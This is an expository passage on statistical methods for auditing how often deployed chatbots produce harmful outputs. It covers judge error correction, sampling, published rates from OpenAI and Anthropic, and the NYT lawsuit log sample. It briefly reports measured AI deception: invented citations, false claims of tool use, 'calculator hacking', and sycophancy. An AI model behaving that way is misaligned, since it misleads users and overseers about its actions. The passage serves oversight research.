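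Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment would be. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would show some unwanted behaviour. They fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities to estimate how quickly higher values become rarer, then extended it to many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the single riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

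A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful as an early warning but too imprecise to base an audit's conclusion on. An estimate of 0.1% would be consistent with true rates from 0.01% to 1%. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same source, and they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast could still help an auditor plan the sample or justify a prior.

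### Harmful outputs in clusters

Harmful outputs often come in groups, because a user who gets one may ask for more. If the auditor draws outputs one at a time from the whole log, this doesn't affect the verdict. Fifty harmful outputs in five conversations are as likely to appear in a simple random sample as fifty in separate conversations.

Clustering matters when the auditor samples whole conversations. This is tempting, because a labeller often has to read the whole conversation to judge one reply. But ten replies from one conversation usually provide less information than ten from different conversations. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

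design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of outputs per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two outputs from the same conversation. With 10 outputs per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A sample of 10,000 outputs from 1,000 conversations is then worth only about 2,700 separate outputs.

At a threshold of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 1,110 clean conversations, or 11,100 outputs, instead of 2,994 separate outputs. Ten outputs from one conversation provide as much evidence as 2.7 separate ones, so sampling whole conversations still saves time if labelling all ten outputs takes less than 2.7 times as long as labelling one in context.

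A clean sample contains no information about the correlation. If harmful conversations were harmful throughout, the correlation would be 1, each conversation would count as a single output, and the auditor would need 2,994 clean conversations. Without good evidence for a lower correlation, it is safer to label one random output per conversation, weighting for the conversation's length, or to make the claim about conversations instead of outputs.

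When a sample does contain failures, an auditor can allow for clusters by resampling whole groups. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that work with files and software, has many related cases built from 76 source tasks. It calculates uncertainty by resampling the tasks, keeping all the cases from each one together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead model software that runs repeatedly. In their model, the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident they are that it does.

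Clusters also make the next period harder to predict, even if the auditor drew each output separately. If one user received all 50 harmful outputs in October, November's rate depends heavily on whether that user returns and whether others copy the prompts. A larger sample from October would give a better estimate of October's rate, but it would still contain only one such user.

### New versions, new users and severe harms

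A harm rate describes a particular model, used by particular people over a particular period. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. They also warned that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Littlewood and Wright's rule leaves out this possibility, because it counts the old version's performance as evidence about the repaired system.

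Suppose a developer replaces its model one week before the end of a four-week log. A clean sample of 2,994 outputs would include about 750 from the new model. With a uniform prior, those 750 support only a claim that the new model's rate is below about 0.4%, which is four times the threshold. The auditor can accept the claim about the whole log, but most of the sample comes from the old model.

One way to reuse old evidence is to argue that conditions have not become worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers self-driving cars that operate in autumn and winter before a change to spring and summer. If the assessor has good reason to believe the new conditions are no more dangerous, conservative Bayesian inference can combine evidence from both periods and reduce the new testing needed. That assumption would be a strong one for a language model, because a new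 version may refuse more requests overall and still answer some that the old one refused.

The second way is to certify only a short period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that before an aircraft enters service, regulators can't collect enough evidence to cover its whole working life. They can seek confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use that experience to support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group, audit its log, and expand. This works best if the early users resemble the later ones, which may not be true of volunteers or paying customers.

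An overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If a group of users accounts for 1% of the log, a sample of 2,994 outputs includes only about 30 of theirs. If none of the sampled outputs is harmful, that result is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 9% in that group. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define the conditions for their claims narrowly. One example covers a single software version in dry city traffic by day, at traffic lights and within a set range of speeds. They treat a neighbouring range of speeds as a separate case.

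Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with logs that record failures without their type. In their example, a safety monitor decides 50,000 times whether to let a car carry on or to intervene. It raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. An assessor who saw only "four failures" in the log could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

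A yes-or-no harm label loses information in the same way. A rude reply and instructions for making a weapon each count as one harmful output, so a developer could reduce rudeness, let dangerous instructions become more common, and still report a lower rate. The auditor can prevent this by recording the severity of each output and setting a separate threshold for the most severe outputs.

That threshold may have to be very low. Angell and colleagues consider a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, which works out to one harmful response a day on average. If the harm is so serious that one a day is too many, an auditor using a uniform prior would need at least three million labels to certify even that rate. The 2,994 clean outputs that support a claim of 0.1% do not rule out up to a thousand severe responses a day.

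## Labelling experiments and errors in judging harm

Every calculation so far assumes the labels are correct, just as election auditors treat a full hand count as the truth. A few misread ballots rarely matter when each candidate has about half the votes. But if only one output in 2,000 is harmful, a labeller who wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 will produce more false alarms than there are harmful outputs.

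### False alarms and missed harms

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a labeller marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the labeller marks as harmless. Together they describe a labeller's errors, whether the labeller is a person or a model judge, which is a language model that labels outputs.

Suppose 0.05% of the outputs in a log are harmful, and a model judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million outputs, 500 are harmful, and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore about 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. A claim that the rate is at most 0.1% would be true, but an auditor who treated the judge's labels as correct would reject it. Even a log with no harmful outputs would have a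 measured rate of about 0.1%.

Low sensitivity has the opposite effect. If the true rate is 0.15% and the judge misses half the harmful outputs but raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 0.075%. The auditor would then accept a false claim after roughly 45,000 labels. Labelling more outputs makes both mistakes more likely, because the measured rate converges on the wrong value.

### Correcting the measured rate

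An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Call the true rate θ, the share of outputs the judge flags p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. The flags consist of correctly flagged harms and false alarms:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, first published in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00045/0.899, which recovers the true rate of 0.05%.

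The auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, give an example from real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Their judge looked for signs of suicide or self-harm risk in 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data. It was labelling what users expressed, not harm done by the chatbot, but the labelling problem is the same. Clinicians who could not see the judge's labels reviewed a random 600 of the conversations and found such signs in 6. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594.

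The judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to about 1.6%. But the specificity was estimated from only 594 negative conversations, so its 95% interval runs from 98.1% to 99.7%, and the corrected rate varies from about 0.5% to 2.1% over that range. The sensitivity is even less certain, because the judge flagged 6 out of 6 harmful conversations, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 54% to 100%. At 54%, the corrected rate would be about 2.9%.

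Running the judge on another million conversations would hardly narrow these ranges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the number of judge labels grows without limit, the calibration set alone determines the width of the confidence interval.

The same limit appears in a Bayesian audit. In each run of the simulation, the auditor draws a sensitivity and specificity from their posteriors, draws a plausible flagged rate, and uses the formula to convert that flagged rate into a true rate. The upset probability is the share of runs in which the true rate exceeds the threshold, excluding runs that give an impossible negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar method to put intervals around corrected rates, redrawing the judge's error rates 10,000 times from a calibration set of 164 items.

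Suppose people have confirmed that 5,000 outputs are harmless, and the judge flags 5 of them. The judge then labels the entire log and flags 0.145%. Even if the auditor knows that the judge's sensitivity is exactly 90%, the upset probability for a threshold of 0.1% is about 8% with a uniform prior on the false-alarm rate. More judge labels cannot reduce this probability. The uniform prior favours the developer, because it adds an imaginary false alarm and so attributes more of the flags to the judge's mistakes. With the Haldane prior, which adds none, the upset probability is about 17%, and the auditor would need about 11,000 confirmed harmless outputs to bring it below 5%. An ordinary audit of this log needs about 12,000 human labels, so the judge saves little work. These figures are direct calculations.

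*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the threshold instead of the estimate. With this judge, a true rate of 0.1% corresponds to a flagged rate of 0.19%. The method subtracts a margin for uncertainty about the judge, which lowers the limit to about 0.12% if the calibration set has 5,000 harmless outputs. The judge flags 0.145% of outputs, so the claim fails even though it is true.

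Feng and colleagues also derived a condition for when a judge is worth using in this way. In the example, the judge's specificity would have to be above about 99.98%. Otherwise, the auditor would do better to use only the human labels in the calibration set. This figure is only a rough guide because the formulas use normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise for rare failures. Their simulations used much higher failure rates, with a threshold of 25% in one case.

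### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human estimate and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the sample:

1. People label a random sample of the log and find a harm rate h.
2. The judge labels the same sample and flags a share a.
3. The judge labels the whole log and flags a share b.
4. The estimate is h + λ(b − a), where λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance.

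In the Ash data, h is 1.0%, a is 1.83% and b is 2.41%. The judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of all the conversations, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few risky ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is about 1.6%. The best λ for these data is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 1.3% and reduces the standard error from 0.41 to 0.28 percentage points. Without a judge, clinicians would have had to label about twice as many conversations to get similar precision.

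For a rare harm, the judge can reduce the variance by at most about its sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. This limit is 55% for Ash (100% × 55%). For the judge in the earlier example it is about 28% (90% × 31%), so the method would still need most of the human labels. An inaccurate judge does little damage, because the auditor can set λ close to zero.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator because it stays accurate when the calibration set and the data under test have different mixes of correct and incorrect answers, a mismatch that can bias prediction-powered inference. This advantage matters little in an audit, where the auditor can draw the human-labelled sample from the log itself. In simulations in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an improved version of prediction-powered inference also remained reliable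 with weak judges.

Both methods give estimates with approximate intervals, which may be inaccurate when a sample contains only five harmful outputs. An auditor who wants an upset probability can instead calculate separate posteriors for the flagged and unflagged outputs and combine them, as in a comparison audit.

Reusing an old calibration set is risky because a judge's error rates depend on which model it judges. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 as a judge of one model's answers and 0.09 as a judge of another's. Applying one model's calibration to both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. An AI developer that replaces its model would therefore need to calibrate its judge again.

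### How well people and models agree

Researchers usually test a judge by measuring its agreement with people. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. A model labelled the messages using 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Agreement between the model and the researchers was 0.57 by kappa, and agreement among the researchers was 0.61 by a related measure. The researchers had revised the codes over three rounds by studying disagreements between people and the model, so labellers new to the codes might agree less.

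In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each judged whether 30 responses broke a given rule. Pairs of people agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the model judge agreed with people 87% of the time (kappa 0.71). Agreement also depends on the type of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, found that kappa between the judge and people was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts.

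Percentage agreement can be very misleading when nearly all items have the same label. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of harmful counselling agreed with one expert 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 because most responses were harmful and chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Nearly everything in an AI log is harmless, so in the earlier example a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 99.95% of outputs.

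Results from a balanced test set are also hard to apply to a log. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a judge's labels with people's on 200 responses, half of which the judge had labelled unsafe. They agreed on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe responses that the judge had labelled safe, so it caught 88% of the unsafe responses in this sample. If it had labelled only 10% of a larger collection unsafe, with the same error rate for each label, it would have caught only about 46%, because 13% of the responses in the much larger "safe" group would have been unsafe.

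A small sample of unflagged items can reveal whether detectors are missing cases. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* examined users' abuse of chatbots and found 4 missed cases among 29 chat turns that neither of two detectors had flagged.

 The resulting estimate in that 2026 paper was that 14% of unflagged turns were missed cases, with an interval from 5.5% to 31%.

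Sharma and colleagues had too little calibration data to support a precise rate for their most common severe category, which they put at 0.076% of conversations. One person had checked their classifiers on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe cases. The classifier they used matched this person's severity rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A cheaper model had first screened out all but 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out the possibility that the main classifier wrongly rated 1% of those 110,233 as severe, and these false alarms alone would amount to 0.074% of all conversations, nearly the whole reported rate. The screening model also made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe in a separate test.

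In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), another study of real chats, false alarms inflated the count for one category. An author labelled about 50 conversations from each of four countries without seeing the model's labels. The model found 78% of the conversations in which users were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. It therefore counted about 2.2 times as many such conversations as the author did.

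A judge can also miss problems because its instructions include no category for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested a deployed food-ordering agent on generated conversations. In one batch of 100, people confirmed 23 defects, while the automated quality gate flagged no conversations. A model judge had identified many such problems, but it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a larger set, it described problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart in 114 conversations and recorded 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores anyway and flagged conversations only for crashes or failures of a few fixed checks. If a judge flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula cannot recover the true rate, because a judge with zero sensitivity would produce zero flags at any true rate.

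### Disputes over the definition of harm

More accurate labelling cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Suppose two people label the same 10,000 outputs and each marks 6 as harmful, but they agree on only 3. Their kappa is about 0.5, not far below the values in Moore and colleagues' study. If an output counts as harmful only when both people mark it, there are 3 harmful outputs, and the upset probability for a threshold of 0.1% is about 1%. If one person's label is enough, there are 9 harmful outputs and the upset probability is about 46%, so the claim passes only under the first rule.

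The auditor therefore has to choose the rule before drawing the sample. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. In the Ash study, two psychologists reviewed 343 flagged conversations and agreed on 332, and a third decided the other 11. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods may need to treat the true label as unknown. For now, the auditor can show how much the definition matters by publishing the upset probability under both a strict and a lenient rule.

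### Blind labelling

Rivest suggests that auditors could send their readings of ballots to a central office, where other people would compare them with the machine's readings, so that the auditors don't see the machine's readings first. He also mentions a proposal to publish a photograph of each ballot with the auditor's interpretation, so that outsiders can check it. In an audit of an AI developer, privacy would usually prevent the auditor from publishing users' chats, but a second auditor could review them confidentially.

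For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a person labelled 2,123 conversations with companion chatbots, and the kappa between those labels and the models' labels was 0.59. The same person then revised the labels while looking at the models' predictions, and the researchers used the revised labels as the truth. Because the revised labels were not independent of the predictions, any model scored against them may look more accurate than it is.

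In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a person labelled 98 outputs without seeing a classifier's labels and agreed with the classifier on 87% of them. The researchers then re-examined only the 13 disagreements and changed 10 of the person's labels to match the classifier's, which raised agreement to 97%. Some of these changes were justified because the person had received incomplete text, but nobody looked for mistakes among the labels that already agreed.

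If an audit rechecks only the outputs that a labeller has marked harmful, the measured harm rate can fall but not rise, because nobody looks for missed harms among the thousands marked harmless. Auditors may be tempted to do this because rechecking the dozen or so flagged outputs takes little work and removes many false alarms. A fairer procedure mixes the flagged outputs with a random selection of unflagged ones and does not tell the second labeller which are which.

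Blind labelling is harder when the developer supplies the judge, the guidelines or the text. If the developer already uses the same judge to block harmful replies, most of the harmful replies in the log will be ones the judge missed. The judge's sensitivity on the log could be close to zero, even if it performed well on a test set. The auditor needs human labels from the log to discover this.

Labellers who follow guidelines risk measuring compliance with company policy instead of harm. In 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80%. The result is useful, but an auditor who used the same standard would be testing responses against the company's definition of good behaviour. Independent labellers could apply their own written definition of harm to the same sample and report how much the rate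 changes.

Technical errors and privacy redactions can remove text that a labeller needs to judge harm. When calculating agreement, *MHSafeEval* left out responses that an expert rated neutral. An auditor cannot drop unclear outputs, because harmful outputs may be more likely to be unclear. Counting them all as harmful avoids underestimating harm, but the claim could not pass at a threshold of 0.1% if even one output in 1,000 was unreadable.

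### Harms that no single output shows

Even a careful labeller can't detect some harms from a single reply. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge did better on errors within a single reply, such as answering in the wrong language, than on errors that depended on earlier turns. In one test, a user with dairy products in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order. A polite confirmation looks harmless unless the labeller also sees the cart. Similarly, the labeller needs the records of what the agent's tools returned to spot an invented price.

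Other harms build up gradually. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, in more than 80% of chatbot messages in the delusional conversations they studied. Few of those messages would look dangerous alone. They gave their model only three earlier messages with each one it labelled, a small part of a conversation that runs to hundreds. In 2026, OpenAI called it a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, because the signals can be subtle and spread across many messages.

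Sometimes even a full conversation doesn't give enough context to judge harm. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly. In another case, the chatbot did not give a hotline number to a user who had mentioned self-harm, but recommended a hotline two sessions later. The clinicians' rules required them to count the first session as a failure, but someone reading all the user's sessions might have judged it less severely.

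The correction formulas rely on error rates estimated by comparing the judge with human labellers, so they cannot account for harms that neither can see. If both see only single replies, the judge may appear to have a sensitivity of 100% even though no harm that develops over a conversation is counted. Labellers need to see the earlier messages and, for agents, the tool records. For harms that build up over weeks, the claim would have to be about users rather than single replies, and the auditor would have to sample users and read their histories.

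## Published harm rates and samples taken from real deployments

Developers now publish some figures on how often their deployed models misbehave, in one case to one decimal place per 100,000 replies. They draw the samples and write the definitions themselves, and another model usually labels the replies, so outsiders can rarely check the results. The closest thing to an independent check of a chatbot's logs came from a lawsuit in which OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The two sides still dispute the quality of that sample.

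### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI published mental health figures in October 2025 that covered both users and messages. Besides its figures on suicide, it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people.

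These figures describe what users wrote. For ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI reported only relative changes, such as the 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its guidelines. An auditor cannot compare a relative change with a threshold without also knowing the rate before or after it, because a 65% cut could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

False alarms could account for the whole 0.01% if the detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000. OpenAI acknowledged that its detectors produce some false alarms, but gave no error rates or intervals for these estimates. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods and definitions developed.

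### Deception rates in system cards

OpenAI also publishes absolute rates in some of its system cards, which are safety reports on new models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a deception rate in production traffic of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A reply counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for instance by inventing a citation or falsely claiming to have run a tool.

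OpenAI got these rates by having a model read the reasoning behind replies in "large samples" of traffic from A/B tests, in which some users receive a new model before its release. OpenAI did not give the sample size or an uncertainty interval, or say whether 1.6% was a share of replies or of conversations.

A later paper by OpenAI researchers, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives separate rates for eight kinds of deception by the same model after its release. They add up to about 0.95% of replies, though the true total is lower if some replies fall into more than one category. The traffic and the categories differed somewhat between the two measurements, and the graders may have too, so both figures could be right. But a developer that wanted to claim a rate below 1% could cite only the later figure.

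### Rates by category for four models

The paper gives the most detailed published rates for any chatbot discussed here. The researchers sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 and had GPT-5 Thinking label the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows the measured rates per 100,000 replies for some kinds of disallowed content in four models, all Thinking versions.

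| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

These rates are far lower than failure rates on OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks", which consist of especially difficult examples from real traffic. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment examples in those benchmarks, more than 300 times its rate in ordinary use.

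Sampling error is small for the more common categories. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 replies, so a rate of 110.2 per 100,000 means that about 770 were flagged for sexual content. If OpenAI had claimed a rate of at most 0.1%, or 100 per 100,000, the probability that the claim was false would be over 99% by direct calculation, assuming the labels were correct. But if the grader wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 5,000, the true rate would be about 0.09% and the claim would be true. A check of a few hundred replies is far too small to measure an error rate that low. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, and the researchers acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

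Chance matters more for rarer harms. The self-harm rate for GPT-5.4 is based on about 26 flagged replies, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. That interval includes GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

The paper also gives no overall harm rate. Its rates for 11 categories of disallowed content from GPT-5.4 add up to about 0.31% of replies, but one reply can belong to several categories, so the share flagged in at least one could be anywhere from 0.11%, the rate for sexual content alone, to 0.31%. If a contract capped harmful replies at 0.2% overall, these figures would not be enough to tell whether the model complied.

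The researchers also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API through which other companies use the models. For technical reasons, they dropped conversations with file attachments too. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic. People seeking help with something dangerous may well prefer Temporary Chats, and the researchers could not tell from their sample whether those chats have a higher rate of harm.

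The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and comparison figures before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. While analysing the results, they found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was really 267.7. The mistake had made their forecasting method look better than it was, and they corrected and reported it. An outside check would be useful because nobody without access to the logs could have noticed this error.

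Outsiders can roughly check a developer's reported rate with public data. The researchers took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, had each newer model write a new final reply, and graded the results. The estimated rates differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 2.4 on average. A check like this could expose a developer that understated its rate tenfold, but it could not distinguish a rate of 0.08% from one of 0.12%.

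### Forecasts for newer models

OpenAI applies the same method to recent private conversations to estimate a model's rates before release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one such estimate, that about 0.056% of replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. OpenAI expected the rate in actual use to be lower, because the estimate ignores safeguards outside the model, but it also warned of sometimes significant biases.

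The method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 give an idea of how large the errors can be. It forecast a harassment rate of 36.5 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 63.4. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as though it had searched for something, the forecast was 1.7 and the measured rate was 35.2. An auditor should therefore treat the 0.056% as a prediction to test once logs exist.

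OpenAI also makes such estimates for its own employees' use of coding agents. In a simulation based on this traffic, it rated 0.01% of GPT-5.5's final turns at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none at 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3, and it caught 97.6%. It caught only 69% on 63 borderline cases, so the rate of serious misbehaviour depends heavily on how many borderline cases there are.

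The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations used a different unit and definition of harm from OpenAI's, so the two companies' rates are not comparable. Both companies could choose which results to publish, and outsiders had to trust that the labels were correct and the logs complete.

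### How the ChatGPT sample came about

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. One of their complaints is that ChatGPT reproduces passages from their articles word for word. The frequency of this regurgitation is a kind of harmful-output rate, and both sides needed logs to estimate it.

OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage, and said it couldn't search them without decompressing them first. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the company and the publishers agreed to use a sample from which they could draw statistical conclusions about all the conversations, but disagreed about its size. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, but accepted 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more.

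A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise, but not in proportion to its size. OpenAI's expert later found 24 cases of regurgitation in the 20 million conversations, which gives a standard error of about 20% of the estimate. A sample of 120 million, six times as large, would have reduced it to about 8%. The larger sample would matter most for a small publisher, because 20 million conversations might contain only one or two copies of its work, or none.

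The publishers chose the conversations themselves, from a list of dates and other metadata that OpenAI supplied. This protected them against OpenAI picking harmless conversations, but not against omissions from the list, a risk Rivest also warned about when ballots are drawn from the scanner's own list.

The sample covered consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). It therefore excluded business accounts, education accounts, the API, and any model released after November 2024.

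### Privacy and the case for a complete sample

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those related to the publishers' work. The publishers demanded the whole sample. They had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200. OpenAI argued that it would be wrong to expose millions of unrelated conversations, many about health, money or relationships, to obtain so few relevant ones.

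OpenAI was removing identifying details but argued that this could not fully protect users. It cited AOL's 2006 release of search records from 650,000 anonymous users, after which New York Times reporters identified one of them.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court thought three safeguards were enough: reducing the sample from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting how the parties could use the data. Stein also noted that users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. Conversations that copied nothing were still relevant because they could support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

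The decision also makes statistical sense, because under OpenAI's proposal the publishers would have seen only the conversations its search found and could not have checked what it missed. The National Law Review makes the similar point that whoever controls the search also decides what counts as a match. An auditor who received only the outputs a developer had flagged as harmful would have the same problem.

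Privacy should be easier to protect when auditing a more common harm. The parties needed millions of conversations because regurgitation is rare. At a threshold of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.05%, a Bayesian audit needs about 12,000 outputs, which labellers could read on the developer's premises.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports the 24 cases as a rate of 0.00012%, or 1.2 per million conversations. It also lists rates from the publishers' own experts: 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The longest copied passages it mentions had 29 and 43 words.

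These rates cannot all have the same denominator. A single case in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, already more than double the rate for The Intercept. That expert may have divided by replies instead of conversations. A reader comparing the percentages might conclude that ChatGPT copied one publisher far less than another, when part of the difference comes from the unit.

If the sample was random and the count is right, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations, and even at this very low rate, every 10 billion would contain about 12,000 cases of regurgitation, with a range of roughly 8,000 to 18,000.

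OpenAI's expert also tested prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 replies. Even if the replies were independent, this result would rule out only rates above about 44 per million, far higher than the rate in the logs. Unlike the logs, which show how often ordinary users get text from the articles, other tests measured what experts could extract when they tried hard. OpenAI's expert used over 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 works, and ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts and special versions of the models, and by OpenAI's account they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works.

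Outsiders still can't check much of this. OpenAI repeated the count of 24 in a 23 October brief, but the full version is under seal, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

### The dispute over missing logs

The publishers dispute that the sample represents ChatGPT's real behaviour. In a motion of 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of continuing the deletions after the court ordered it to preserve the data. They also alleged that OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations they had selected, and redacted the rest so heavily that the sample became "unusable". They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial regurgitation.

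These are one side's allegations. OpenAI said the compression is routine for a service with hundreds of millions of conversations a month. It also denied breaking any agreement to hand over the full sample, saying the parties had not yet discussed which conversations it would produce. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting on 2 November for a ruling on the motions for summary judgment.

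Each alleged defect could affect the count differently. Deletion matters if the missing conversations differed from the rest. If a tenth of all conversations were missing and regurgitation was ten times as common among them, the true rate would be about 2.3 per million, nearly double the measured one. Replacing selected conversations would cause a similar bias if the substitutes were less likely to contain news. Heavy redaction could hide copying in the remaining conversations, because removing a name from the middle of a copied passage leaves two shorter matches.

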